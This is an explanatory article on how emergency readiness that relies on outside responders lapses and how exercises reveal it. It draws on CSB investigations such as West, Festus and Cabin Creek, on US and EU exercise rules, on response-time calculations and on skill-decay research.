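# Emergency response that depends on outside responders: how readiness lapses and how inspections and drills reveal it

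## What it means to depend on outside responders

Many hazardous sites plan to rely on outside responders in an emergency. A fertiliser depot counts on the town's fire service, an oil terminal on a spill contractor, and a small chemical works on the county's hazardous-materials team. This is usually sensible because a standing crew is expensive and can go years without a call. However, it divides the work between the site's staff, who know the hazard, and the responders, who have the equipment. The emergency plan describes what the two groups can do together, and staff can go on believing it when it is no longer true or never was.

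On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, a depot in West, Texas, where the fire service consisted of volunteers. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, states in *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) that residents reported smoke to the 911 centre at about 7:29 pm and that the building exploded roughly 20 minutes later. The blast killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people. A later CSB digest, *Emergency Planning and Response*, puts the depot's stock of fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, which can detonate in a fire, at 40 to 60 tons.

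The firefighters had water on the fire well before the explosion, through two small hoses fed from an engine's tank, but they lacked a water supply beyond that tank. The hydrant they chose was 1,600 feet away, near the high school. The crew of the second engine laid 1,000 feet of hose and found the line about 700 feet short. One firefighter then drove the other engine, which carried more hose, back to the hydrant and connected it, but did not lay the missing length. He had not returned to the end of the line when the building blew up. The assistant chief had radioed for a ladder truck, but none was available.

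Dispatchers had also paged neighbouring departments. Some of their volunteers were taking a medical class a few blocks away. Others responded at about 8:15 pm, long after the blast.

More water might only have kept the crew there longer. The CSB report notes that nobody should fight an ammonium nitrate fire past its earliest stage, so the right response was to pull back and clear the neighbourhood. The chief and his assistant were considering a total evacuation, but neither believed that the fertiliser would explode. The department had done no pre-incident planning, so no one had visited the depot beforehand to work out what was stored there and how to deal with a fire in it. The CSB digest adds that Texas firefighter training did not cover this fertiliser's explosion hazard. According to a CSB list of cases from September 2017, the department had no duty to plan for such a fire, and its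 volunteers had no duty to train for chemical fires.

### Readiness and the ways of testing it

An *outside responder* is a person or organisation that a site does not employ but whose help its emergency plan depends on. Examples include the West volunteers, a contractor on retainer, or a government team in the state capital. *Mutual aid* is an agreement under which organisations lend each other people and equipment in an emergency. These organisations can be fire departments, as around West, or neighbouring plants.

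*Readiness* is the ability to carry out a stated response task, to a stated standard, within a stated time, today. The definition is this specific so that readiness can be checked. "The fire service will attend" names no task, and the fire service did attend at West. "Two engines will deliver a continuous water supply to the north door within 15 minutes" (an invented example) can be checked, and the check may well show that they can't.

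A *lapsed capability* is an ability that once existed and is still documented as current, but that nobody could now deliver. West is a poor example because no capability to respond to an ammonium nitrate fire had existed there. Someone looking for the fault tends to find a gap in the files when a capability never existed, but a lapsed one leaves genuine certificates, signed agreements and an old exercise report.

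Sites test readiness in three main ways. In a *tabletop exercise*, participants talk through their response to a scenario without moving people or equipment. A *drill* is a practical test of one response task, such as calling out a team or closing a valve. In a *full-scale exercise*, several organisations deploy people and equipment together. Each can catch problems that the others miss. In a tabletop exercise at West, participants might have asked whether to fight the fire at all, if someone in the room knew enough to raise the question. They probably would not have found that the hose was too short, because that required laying it out.

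### Three ways to arrange a response

A site can keep its own response team, which is the expensive choice. *Emergency Response*, a chapter of the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance for chemical sites, lists the requirements: a response plan, training, regular updates as the plant changes, and procedures for using, inspecting and testing the equipment. In return, the site gets responders who know the plant and are already on site.

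A site with its own response team still depends on outsiders. Local authorities handle evacuation and sheltering beyond the fence, and coordination with them can fail even when the team does its job. At the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, in 2008, the company's fire brigade, with mutual aid from local departments, contained a fire that followed a fatal explosion. But poor communication between the company's commanders and the local emergency agency delayed the order for about 40,000 residents to shelter indoors, according to the CSB digest. A site's own resources can also run out. The CITGO refinery in Corpus Christi almost used up its stored firefighting water on the first day of a 2009 fire. Help came about 11.5 hours after the release began, from a barge pumping salt water from the ship channel. The CSB list records that transfer hoses burst and two pump engines failed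 during the operation.

The opposite choice is to rely on outside help alone, with staff raising the alarm, getting out and waiting. For a very small business, this may be the only responsible policy. EPA gives the example of an ammonia retailer with one full-time employee, whom nobody should expect to fight a tank fire. Relying on outsiders saves money, but it shifts the risk to people who know the hazard less well. When chlorine escaped from a repackaging plant in Glendale, Arizona, in 2003, 14 people needed treatment, ten of them police officers. None of the officers who entered the danger area wore breathing protection. In Dalton, Georgia, the following year, hazardous-materials teams arrived at a toxic release without enough protective or air-monitoring equipment.

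EPA still requires a site with no response capability of its own to ensure an effective response to any release, and to look elsewhere if the local fire service cannot provide one. The site can hire a contractor, join a mutual aid agreement, or pay for the equipment and training that the fire service lacks. It can also settle for a defensive response, which may mean evacuating people and letting the fire burn itself out. At West, that last option would have meant losing the building, which was destroyed anyway.

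In a mixed arrangement, the site takes the first action itself and outside responders then take over. For example, an operator shuts a valve from the control room, a fixed spray system starts, and the fire service arrives to a smaller emergency. This often looks like the best option for a hazard that grows within minutes, because the first action happens before outside responders arrive and the site needs to train its staff for only a few tasks.

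The weakness is that every later step depends on that first action. At a chlorine plant near Festus, Missouri, in 2002, a transfer hose ruptured and the emergency shutdown valves failed to close properly. Corrosion had disabled them, and the company's testing programme had not detected it. The plant released 48,000 pounds of chlorine, and 66 people sought treatment. If a plan assumes that a valve will be closed before the fire service starts its part, a valve that stays open changes the fire service's job and may require different equipment.

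### The duties that produce the paperwork

Most of the documents that are later taken as proof of readiness exist because a law requires them. In the United States, the main source of these requirements at chemical sites is EPA's Risk Management Program, which covers sites holding listed toxic or flammable substances above set quantities. It sorts sites with any process above its lowest regulatory level into two classes. A "responding" site uses its own employees or contractors against a release, even if the fire service helps. A "non-responding" site leaves the release to local public responders. EPA concedes that the two classes do not cover every arrangement, and arrangements that mix the two fit neither class neatly. Staff who only shut a valve on a small leak may not count as responding, but EPA expects that exception to cover only the most minor incidents. A site whose plan has employees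 put on breathing apparatus and go in to stop a leak is a responding site.

The class determines what the site has to exercise. The duties below come from the guidance and from EPA's June 2026 fact sheet, *Risk Management Program Emergency Response Exercises*.

| Duty | Who has it | How often | What it leaves on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with local responders | Both classes | Every year | Names, contact details, dates and nature of the contact |
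| Notification exercise: calling everyone on the emergency contact list | Both classes | Every year | A written record, kept for five years |
| Tabletop exercise | Responding sites | At least every three years | An evaluation report within 90 days |
| Field exercise, with people and equipment deployed | Responding sites | At least every ten years, unless local agencies agree in writing that this is impractical | An evaluation report within 90 days |

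Oddly, the sites that depend most on outside responders have the least to test. A non-responding site can meet its exercise duty with a round of telephone calls. The calls are useful because they catch wrong numbers and contacts who have left, but they don't test whether the people who answer could deal with a release. EPA requires less of these sites because it does not want to force small retailers to build fire brigades. That is a fair reason not to require a retailer to have its own crew, but it doesn't explain why nobody has to see the fire service's crew at work.

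Local responders have no duties under the programme. A responding site must invite them to its exercises, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller's copy of the rule, but they may decline. A "field exercise" in EPA's sense may therefore involve only one organisation, and would then fall short of a full-scale exercise. If local agencies will not take part in the yearly coordination, the site documents its attempts and tries again the next year. Those records can satisfy the coordination duty even if no agency replied, but the site must still ensure an effective response.

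Readiness can also lapse over time. EPA counts any field exercise held after 15 March 2017 as valid for ten years, so a site that ran one in April 2017 is covered until April 2027, even if people who took part have since retired. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, the risk management plan that the site submits must give contact details for the responders with whom the site last coordinated and the date of that coordination. An inspector needs other evidence to find out what those responders can do.

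Training duties come largely from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. According to EPA, OSHA's standard on hazardous waste operations and emergency response sets detailed requirements for any site that keeps its own response capability, covering the plan, employee training, medical monitoring and record-keeping. A site whose staff only evacuate needs just a simpler emergency action plan. An EPA regulation extends the standard to state and local governments in states that run no OSHA programme of their own. But the CSB found that no standardised training requirement applied to volunteer firefighters across the country, and that some of them learn mostly on the job. A site can therefore have perfect training records for its own employees without knowing what training its outside responders have had. EPA also warns operators that a written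 plan is only one part of a response programme.

European law puts part of the testing duty on public authorities. Under the European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012, the operator of an upper-tier site (one with the largest quantities of dangerous substances) writes an internal emergency plan, and a designated authority writes an external plan for the surrounding area. Operators and authorities must review and test their plans at least every three years. Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 make the local authority responsible for the external plan and keep the three-year limit. These laws do more than the American rule to test the outside responders' part of the response, but neither the directive nor the British regulations specify how much equipment must be deployed for a test to count.

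### What is in force in late 2026

The American rule has changed repeatedly since 2017, when EPA adopted new response and exercise requirements. EPA then paused key provisions, rescinded or modified some of them in 2019 and restored many in 2024. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), announced in February, would loosen the programme again. The text of the proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would change the provisions on notifying responders and on emergency exercises, among others.

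As of the start of December, the EPA did not seem to have finalized its revisions to the Risk Management Program regulations. The law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that the comment period had closed and that a final rule was expected later in the year. The federal regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget lists the revisions at the proposed-rule stage.

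The existing dates therefore hold. A responding site must complete a tabletop exercise before 21 December 2026 and a field exercise by 15 March 2027, unless an earlier field exercise still counts. In *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again*, the lawyers Duvall, Lanham and colleagues (2026) note that the proposal would alter several obligations due to begin in May 2027. Both exercise deadlines fall before then, so a site that waits for the outcome of the proposal could miss them.

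A separate Clean Water Act requirement applies to certain sites near navigable water, which must submit response plans for worst-case spills of hazardous substances. A final rule published in October moves the deadline from June 2027 to June 2030, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026), but the sites must still prepare the plans.

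### How often investigators find fault

By February 2017, 16 CSB investigations had found deficiencies in how a site, a community or its emergency responders dealt with a chemical accident. They led to 46 recommendations on emergency response, of which 37 were closed and nine were open. The count of 16 is old, and it can't be read as a failure rate, because the board investigates accidents that went badly and nobody has compared those cases with the number of times a fire service arrived and knew what to do.

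The kinds of fault are more informative than the count. Most of the recommendations concern one of seven things:

- training for responders, including training on hazardous materials;
- local emergency planning, with community response plans and teams;
- systems for warning the public;
- use of a recognised command structure;
- emergency exercises;
- sharing of information between sites, responders and the community;
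- communication during the emergency itself, down to whether radios work together.

Outside responders usually fall short because of gaps in training and communication, and rarely because they lack fire engines. Atchison, Kansas, is a typical case. In October 2016 a delivery driver connected a sulphuric acid hose to the wrong tank at a plant owned by MGPI Processing, and the reaction sent a toxic cloud over the town. The city and county held regular exercises, but the CSB digest reports that most of the recent ones had dealt with infectious disease, gunmen and severe weather, and none with an accident at a chemical plant. Asking beforehand whether responders trained regularly would therefore not have revealed the gap. The town's mass-notification system sent no alerts because staff had not had enough training to use it, and hospitals waited up to two hours for commanders to tell them directly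 which chemicals were involved.

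## Working out whether outside help can arrive in time

Well-trained responders can still arrive too late. A site can often find this out before paying for a drill by comparing two lengths of time on paper. The *hazard window* is the time from the start of an incident to the point after which a given response no longer prevents the harm. *Response time* is the time from the start of the incident to the first effective action, including detection, calling, travel, entry and set-up. Outside help can prevent the harm only if the response time is shorter than the hazard window.

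Both clocks start when the incident starts. A fire service's records often start later, at the call or the dispatch, so they leave out the minutes before anyone noticed the leak. At West, the fire must have started before anyone reported smoke.

A site also needs a separate time window for each response it relies on, rather than one for the whole emergency. After a toxic gas leak, a warning to the business next door may be useless after five minutes, but closing the valve after half an hour may still prevent most of the harm.

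### Adding up the steps

Response time has six parts, which the site adds together:

response time = detection + call + dispatch and turnout + travel + site access and briefing + set-up and entry

In an invented example, a pipe at a small chemical works starts to leak toxic gas at 100 kilograms a minute. The site estimates that the nearest houses are safe until three tonnes have escaped, so the valve must be closed within 30 minutes. This estimate is crude, since the danger from a real gas cloud also depends on the wind and the rate of the leak. Only the hazardous-materials team in the next town has the suits needed to reach the valve.

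| Step | What happens | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A gas alarm sounds and an operator confirms that it is real | 4 | 4 |
| Call | The operator finds the supervisor, who calls the emergency number | 3 | 7 |
| Dispatch and turnout | The dispatcher alerts the team, whose members gather and set off | 8 | 15 |
| Travel | The team drives to the site | 14 | 29 |
| Site access and briefing | Someone opens the gate and explains what is leaking and where | 6 | 35 |
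| Set-up and entry | The team plans the entry, puts on suits and walks to the valve | 20 | 55 |

The times add up to 4 + 3 + 8 + 14 + 6 + 20 = 55 minutes, but the window is 30 minutes. By the time someone closes the valve, 5.5 tonnes of gas have escaped.

The team reaches the gate at minute 29, one minute inside the window. A plan that promised "hazardous-materials team on site within 30 minutes" would be accurate, but the houses would still be in danger. The team's own log would show an even shorter time, 22 minutes from dispatch to arrival. A plan like this can pass a review without anyone lying if the reviewer measures only the time until the truck arrives. That is an easy mistake to make because arrival is the time that people write down.

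### Why the slow cases matter most

An average response time can look safe even when help sometimes arrives too late. Suppose a team takes 20 minutes on nine call-outs and 70 minutes on the tenth. Its average is 25 minutes, which is within a 30-minute window, but it arrives too late one time in ten.

Some of the things that slow a call-out also cause emergencies. A storm that damages a tank can also block the road. Other delays depend on the time of day. On a weekday morning, volunteers are at their jobs, and on a busy night the nearest engine may already be at another fire. Several steps can therefore slow down together, so the total response time varies far more than a planner would guess from looking at each step alone.

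Suppose the six steps in the example have standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread around an average) of 2, 1, 3, 4, 2 and 5 minutes. If the steps vary independently, a quick turnout will often offset part of a slow drive, and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of the squares, about 7.7 minutes. If all the steps slow down together, the standard deviations add up to 17 minutes. A response one standard deviation slower than average then takes 72 minutes instead of 63.

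A cautious site uses a response time that the team would beat on, say, nine call-outs out of ten, and compares it with the low end of its estimate of the time available. If help would arrive in time only on average figures, a slower response or a faster-developing emergency could mean it arrives too late.

Published standards for fire services also use percentiles. The 2020 edition of NFPA 1710, the National Fire Protection Association's standard for career departments, allows 80 seconds for turnout to a fire and 240 seconds for the first engine to travel, and departments should meet those times on 90% of calls. NFPA 1720, the matching standard for volunteer departments, calls for six firefighters within 14 minutes in rural areas on 80% of calls, so a department can meet it and still be late on one call in five. The 14 minutes also start after dispatch, and the standard is written for house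 fires, which don't require chemical suits. A site can use such figures to fill in only two or three rows of the table.

### What each remedy buys

Once the steps are in a table, a site can see what a proposed improvement would achieve. The figures below continue the invented example.

| Remedy | What changes | Minutes to first effective action | Inside the 30-minute window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55 | No |
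| Faster detection and an automatic call | Detection falls from 4 to 1, the call from 3 to 1 | 50 | No |
| Pre-placed equipment and a briefing in advance | Access falls from 6 to 2, set-up from 20 to 12 | 43 | No |
| Both of these | | 38 | No |
| On-site team | 4 to detect, 1 to alert, 5 to gather, 20 to set up and enter | 30 | No, there is no margin |
| On-site team with pre-placed equipment | Set-up falls to 12 | 22 | Yes |
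| Remote shut-off valve | 4 to detect, 1 to press the button | 5 | Yes, if the valve closes |
| Smaller inventory | The pipe can release only 2.5 tonnes | 55 | The houses stay below the danger level |

Better detectors are often the easiest thing to buy, but here they would save only five minutes because most of the delay comes later. Even with a perfect detector and an instant call, 48 minutes of delay would remain. Better detectors would help far more at a site where a leak could go unnoticed all night.

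An on-site team saves less time than one might expect. It avoids the drive, but its members still need to put on suits, check their air supply and agree on who goes in. A site that pays for a team without timing these steps may spend a great deal on one that arrives only at the end of the time available.

The remote valve saves the most time because an operator can take the first effective action without going near the gas. If the valve jams, as the valves at Festus did, the response time goes back to 55 minutes, or longer if staff first spend several minutes working out what has happened.

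Keeping a smaller inventory is the only remedy on the list that works even if nobody acts. It does not speed up the response, but the site no longer needs a fast response to protect the houses. The drawback is more frequent deliveries, each of which requires connecting a hose that could leak.

### The version used in nuclear security

Nuclear security engineers have made the same comparison since the 1970s, with a thief or saboteur in place of the leak. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, described the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, a method developed at Sandia Laboratories that was simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. It estimates the probability of interruption. The abstract of *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, a later version for personal computers, defines this as the probability that guards will arrive before the adversary has completed the task.

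The user lists the tasks on the adversary's path, such as cutting a fence and breaking open a door, with an average time and a standard deviation for each. The user also enters the guards' response time and its standard deviation, the chance that each sensor detects the intruder, and the chance that the alarm gets through to the guards. For a path with one sensor, the formula is:

P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × P(R|A)

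*EASI Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, calculates the probability of interruption, P(I). For a single sensor, P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × P(R|A). P(D) is the probability of detection and P(C) is the probability of communication to the guards, so their product is the probability of an alarm. P(R|A) is the probability that, after an alarm, the guards arrive before the adversary finishes. This happens when the adversary's remaining delay is longer than the guards' response time, and the model treats both times as normally distributed. With several sensors, the model calculates the three-part product for each, weights it by the probability that every earlier sensor missed the adversary, and adds the results.

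Suppose an intruder needs one minute to cut the fence, one to cross the yard, three to break the door and four to open the vault. The guards need six minutes to respond to an alarm. An alarm at the fence leaves nine minutes of delay, and one at the start of the work on the door leaves seven. If the first alarm comes when the intruder starts on the vault, only four minutes remain, and the guards will arrive too late. The door is therefore the *critical detection point*, the last point on the path at which the remaining delay is longer than the guards' response time. A camera inside the vault would detect the intruder too late for the guards to stop the theft, though it may help the police identify the thief afterwards.

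Suppose the door has one sensor, with a 90% chance of detection and a 95% chance that the alarm gets through. The standard deviations are 1.2 minutes for the remaining delay and 0.9 minutes for the guards' response time. The average margin is one minute, and its standard deviation is the square root of 1.2² + 0.9², or 1.5 minutes. The chance that the margin is positive is then about 75%. This gives P(I) = 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.75, or about 64%, so the response would fail more than one time in three even though the guards arrive with a minute to spare on average.

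The critical detection point is also useful at chemical sites. In the leak example, 51 of the 55 minutes come after detection, but the window is 30 minutes. Even if a sensor detected the leak immediately, the response would be 21 minutes late. With an on-site team and pre-placed equipment, 18 minutes come after detection, so the response would be in time if the alarm sounded within the first 12 minutes. The site can then decide whether its detectors are good enough to do that.

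To use this model, a chemical site has to replace the responders' arrival time with the time of their first effective action. The model counts the guards' arrival as success because guards are assumed to be able to at least delay the adversary until more come, but a hazardous-materials team does not slow a gas leak by reaching the gate. Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the failures are independent, and a power cut that disables the sensor may disable the telephone as well.

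### Two hazard windows from May 2026

Two American tank emergencies within a week show how much hazard windows can differ. At about 7:09 am on 26 May, a tank failed at the Nippon Dynawave Packaging paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing eleven employees. It released about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a caustic solution for turning wood chips into pulp, stored at around 200 degrees Fahrenheit. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Tank Failure at Nippon Dynawave Packaging Company* (2026), the tank stood in a courtyard with no barrier to contain a spill. Maintenance workers were waiting for their morning meetings on the ground floors of the surrounding buildings.

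Those workers could have been saved only if help had reached them almost immediately, and even a fire engine parked at the gate would have been too late. Rescue was still worth attempting, but the mill did not tell its volunteer first-aid team what had spilled when it radioed them. One member, thinking the liquid was water, waded in to reach a colleague and was seriously burned.

The company had ten months to act before the tank failed. In July 2025, an inspection contractor found the lower part of the tank thinner than the minimum safe thickness and reported that it was "not fit for continued service" unless repaired. The company arranged two more external inspections, which also found large areas that were too thin, but it did not repair the shell or reduce the amount of liquid in the tank. The Chemical Safety Board has not yet determined why the tank failed. Whatever the cause, nobody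 can respond in time to a sudden collapse, so a site that receives a report like this can only prevent one or keep people out of the way.

Stephen Kmiotek, a professor of chemical engineering, told the Associated Press that about one in a million chemical tanks fails each year. That rate is for tanks in general and can't be used to estimate the risk from one that has already failed an inspection.

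The other emergency began a few days earlier at GKN Aerospace in Garden Grove, California, and lasted through the Memorial Day weekend. A tank held 7,000 gallons of methyl methacrylate, a liquid used to make acrylic plastic. When the liquid gets warm, it starts to solidify, which releases heat and speeds up the reaction. The local fire authority suspected the tank's cooling system had failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Industry was warned for years about chemical ‘runaway’ dangers* reported that the gauge read 77 degrees Fahrenheit on Friday, 90 on Saturday and at least 100 on Sunday. Authorities had time to move about 50,000 people out of the area.

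The emergency lasted for days, but not every response could wait that long. The simplest way to stop the reaction was to pump in a neutralising agent, but the tank's valves had clogged, apparently because the chemical had started to solidify inside them. The clogged valves also prevented crews from draining the tank. It was too late to neutralise the chemical, but there was still time to evacuate people and cool the tank, so crews sprayed the outside with water and waited. A plan that relied on a specialist contractor to bring the neutralising agent would have failed.

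The temperature gauge also could not read above 100 degrees. From Sunday, officials knew that the tank was at least that hot, but not how much hotter, so it was hard to judge how much time remained. On Monday, they confirmed that a crack in the tank had relieved the pressure, which ruled out the explosion they feared most. Cooling appears to have worked, but nobody had planned on a crack. Operators who expect an emergency to develop slowly need instruments that keep working beyond the normal range, or they cannot tell when time is about to run out.

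### Planned and actual arrival at Festus and Cabin Creek

At the chlorine plant near Festus, automatic valves were supposed to stop a release. For an uncontrolled release, the written plan called for either the company's own response team or an off-site hazardous-materials team, without specifying when to use each. On 14 August 2002, both the valves and the company's team failed within minutes.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Chlorine Release* (2003) found that two of the corroded valves needed more than 40 foot-pounds of torque to turn, but their actuators could supply only five. Staff had pressed the shutdown button every day, but the procedure did not require anyone to check that the valves had moved. Pre-placed equipment saves time only if people can still reach it during an incident. The workers on the company's response team were trained and had four sets of breathing apparatus, but the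 equipment was poorly organised and kept in the repackaging building, close to the leak, so they could not collect it as they fled.

The rest of the response depended on outsiders. The hose burst at about 9:20 am and the operations manager called 911 at 9:27. Volunteer firefighters arrived within ten minutes of the call, and their chief immediately asked for the county's hazardous-materials team. The volunteers started searching for victims and evacuating neighbours straight away, although going door to door took more than an hour. They did not close the valves, which had to wait for the county team. That team's duty officer was notified at 9:45, and most of the team had arrived by 11:15. Its members then took 45 minutes for medical checks, planning and putting on protective suits, and entered at about noon.

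The team first closed the valve that fed the burst hose, but chlorine was also flowing through a second line, and the leak stopped only when they closed the valve on that line too. An outsider cannot easily know about such a route through the pipework. The four people who went in sensibly included a plant employee with hazardous-materials training.

The board's list of delays shows why some responses take much longer than most. The duty officer had to contact the incident commander before paging the full team, and the page took 15 minutes to go out. He and several other volunteers needed permission to leave their jobs. He then lost another 15 minutes in traffic at some roadworks, because he was not allowed to fit emergency lights to his own car and so could not use the shoulder. The team's truck went to the wrong one of two command posts. These were ordinary problems, but a planner who drove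 the route on a quiet day would have found none of them. At the board's estimated flow of 16,000 pounds an hour, every 15 minutes of delay released about 4,000 more pounds of chlorine.

The rescue plan itself was at fault at Cabin Creek, Xcel Energy's hydroelectric plant in the Colorado mountains. On 2 October 2007, painters were recoating a penstock, a tunnel that carries water to the turbines. Solvent caught fire while they were cleaning a sprayer, and the fire was between five men and the tunnel's only exit. The Chemical Safety Board's *Xcel Energy Hydroelectric Plant Penstock Fire* (2010) reports that Xcel and its contractor, RPI Coating, planned for Xcel staff to call 911.

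Someone called for help eight minutes after the fire started. The caller did not explain that the fire was in a confined space, and the dispatcher sent crews to a fire on the "surface deck". Sheriff's officers arrived at 2:11 pm, followed by local volunteers who had neither the training nor the equipment for the tunnel. About 45 minutes after the fire began, four firefighters went in anyway, but smoke forced them back after roughly 200 feet. The fire was about 1,450 feet inside. Radio contact with the trapped men ended at about 2:45 pm, and all five died of smoke inhalation.

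The table gives the minutes from the start of each incident.

| | Festus | Cabin Creek |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | 7 | 8 |
| First outside responders on site | About 17 | 16 |
| Qualified team on site | 115 (most of the team) | 105 |
| Entry by a team able to reach the source or the victims | About 160 | 230 |

The first two rows look reasonable, and a plan is most likely to quote them. The delay comes later. At Cabin Creek, the qualified team from the Denver area did not go in when it arrived, because nobody could tell its members whether there was still a danger of explosion. A mine rescue team finally entered at 5:45 pm.

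Planners could have discovered before the fire that outside help would arrive too late. The nearest certified rescue service that the board identified was about an hour and a quarter away by road. The trapped men lived for roughly 50 minutes, so travel alone would have taken too long, and the other five steps could only add to the delay. Although planners could not have predicted exactly how long the men would survive, they could have known that people trapped behind a solvent fire in a tunnel would not have 75 minutes. Federal workplace rules already required the companies to provide their own competent rescuers or to assess an outside service's ability to do the job, but the companies did neither.

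The Chemical Safety Board concluded that a qualified team waiting outside the tunnel would probably have controlled the fire and saved the men. The companies could also have removed the hazard by using a non-flammable cleaning solvent or having the crew clean the sprayer outside.

### The danger of acting before the team is ready

Sending whoever is nearest can shorten the response time, but it can also put those people in serious danger. On 2 April 2019, a pipe fitting broke at the KMCO chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, and released a cloud of isobutylene, a highly flammable gas. Two control-board operators put on breathing apparatus, walked into the cloud, closed valves by hand and turned on water sprays. The cloud ignited while they were still inside, killing one and badly burning the other. The company's emergency response team started putting on its protective equipment about three minutes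 after the explosion, according to *Employer “Did Not Properly Limit” Emergency Response Role of Operations Staff*, a summary of the US Chemical Safety Board's findings by AIHA, the occupational hygiene association.

Judged by response time alone, the operators did well, because they reached the valves before the response team had begun to dress. But they left a safe place to do so, and their breathing apparatus protected only their lungs, not the rest of their bodies, from a fire. Cutting the 20 minutes for set-up and entry in the earlier example would be dangerous for the same reason, because most of that time is spent on keeping the entry team alive. A site fails the test if the response fits the available time only when people skip their protection.

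Waiting for the team would not have stopped the KMCO leak in time either. According to Safety+Health's *Safety board report offers insight into emergency response planning*, the CSB said plans and training should make clear which releases plant workers may deal with and which they must leave to a qualified team. The board's chair, Steve Owens, also criticised KMCO for ignoring industry guidance on remote isolation equipment, which would have let its employees stop the leak from a safe distance.

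## How readiness lapses while the records still look good

When a site times its response team at 22 minutes, the result shows how fast those people were, with that equipment, on that day. The site files the result and relies on it. Over the next few years, one member of the team retires, a maintenance crew borrows two of the suits, and a contractor puts a fence across the shortest way to the valve. Nobody has falsified the record, but the 22 minutes still on file may no longer be how long a response would take.

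Each of these changes is small and made for a sensible reason, so none prompts anyone to time the response again. Most leave evidence, but usually outside the emergency file.

### Skills that nobody uses

Winfred Arthur and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), combined 53 articles on skills that people learn and then don't use. People lost very little within a day of training, but after more than a year without practice, their performance had fallen by an average of 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, someone who was average at the end of the course would by then do worse than about 92% of a newly trained group. Physical skills declined less than mental ones, so a member of a chemical team might still get into a suit quickly after a year but choose the wrong suit for the gas.

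Resuscitation is a useful comparison because many health workers learn it, few need it often, and a training dummy can measure how well they do it. *A Systematic Review of Retention of Adult Advanced Life Support Knowledge and Skills in Healthcare Providers* (Yang and colleagues, 2012) concluded that knowledge and skills both decline within six months to a year of training, and that skills decline faster. A refresher that consists of slides and a quiz therefore checks knowledge, which lasts longer than skills.

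In *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-Quality Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* (2019), Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned hospital staff to practise CPR every month or every three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58% of the monthly group met a strict standard for chest compressions, compared with 26% of the three-month group, 21% of the six-month group and 15% of the twelve-month group.

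These results count against the yearly refresher. An emergency can fall on any day, so under a yearly schedule the average gap since training is six months, and half of emergencies come later than that. With quarterly practice the average gap is about six weeks. The yearly record also overstates the team's readiness, because the instructor signs people off at the end of the session, when they are at their best. Moving from yearly to half-yearly sessions may not help much, judging by the small difference between 15% and 21%. Short, frequent practice of the few most important actions seems a better use of the time.

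The figures apply only roughly to emergency teams. Much of the research behind the 1998 analysis tested individuals on laboratory tasks, and one person performs chest compressions from memory for a few minutes. An entry team has checklists and a supervisor, and real calls keep some of its skills fresh. A town firefighter who wears breathing apparatus every week will not forget how to put it on, but may not have dealt with chlorine since the training course.

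A team also needs several people to get things right at once. If each of four members has an 80% chance of doing their part to standard, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴, or 41%. That chance would be higher if they caught each other's errors. The studies are good evidence that skills fade over months rather than decades, but they don't show how often a particular team will fail. For that team, the relevant date is when each person last did the task, which can be much earlier than the date on the certificate.

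### People, equipment and telephone numbers

When a trained person leaves, the team loses all of that person's skill at once. If 15% of a team leaves each year, 61% of the people who took part in a tabletop exercise remain after three years, when an American chemical site with its own responders must hold the next one. After ten years, the longest gap EPA allows between field exercises, about 20% of participants remain, but the exercise still meets the requirement. To see the loss, someone has to compare the list of participants with this month's duty roster. This takes a few minutes, but no rule described so far requires it.

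Equipment is harder to track because an inventory mostly shows what a site has bought. Batteries lose their charge and rubber seals harden in storage, or another department borrows a pump and keeps it. In December 1977, four months after the first tanker left the oil terminal at Valdez, Alaska, a state official checked the spill equipment there against the list in the contingency plan and found that 137 of the 170 items were broken or missing.

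James Woodle, who became the terminal's marine superintendent in the early 1980s, found a similar problem with its boom, the floating barrier that holds oil in place. Five lengths lay in a row where an inspector could count them. When he proposed inflating all five, colleagues told him never to suggest it. There were not enough people to deploy five at once, and nobody was sure that three of them worked. The staff kept two for drills and had never used the others. When every drill uses the same few items, the unused ones deserve a closer look.

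It is even harder to notice when contact details and site layouts go out of date. A tank is moved, a gate gets a new lock, or an expert changes jobs, and nobody updates the plan. Comparing the site map with recent building permits will catch some of these changes, and calling the listed phone numbers will catch more. A dead number is easy to replace but still deserves attention, because if nobody has called the numbers, probably nobody has checked the things that are harder to check.

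BP's plan for an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico listed many incorrect contacts. It dated from 2009, the year before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded and its well began to leak, so it would have looked current to anyone who checked only the revision date. The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* reported that the 582-page plan named Professor Peter Lutz as a national wildlife expert, although he had died in 2005. The plan also gave wrong names and numbers for several marine specialists at Texas A&M University, and out-of-service numbers for two offices that rescue stranded sea mammals.

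The same plan listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none of them live there. The telephone numbers had presumably been correct once, but the wildlife list never was, and someone most likely copied it from a plan for colder water. Mother Jones (2010) cited the errors, many of which the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) had identified, as evidence that the federal regulator was paying no attention when it approved such plans. That conclusion seems fair, at least for the pages containing these errors.

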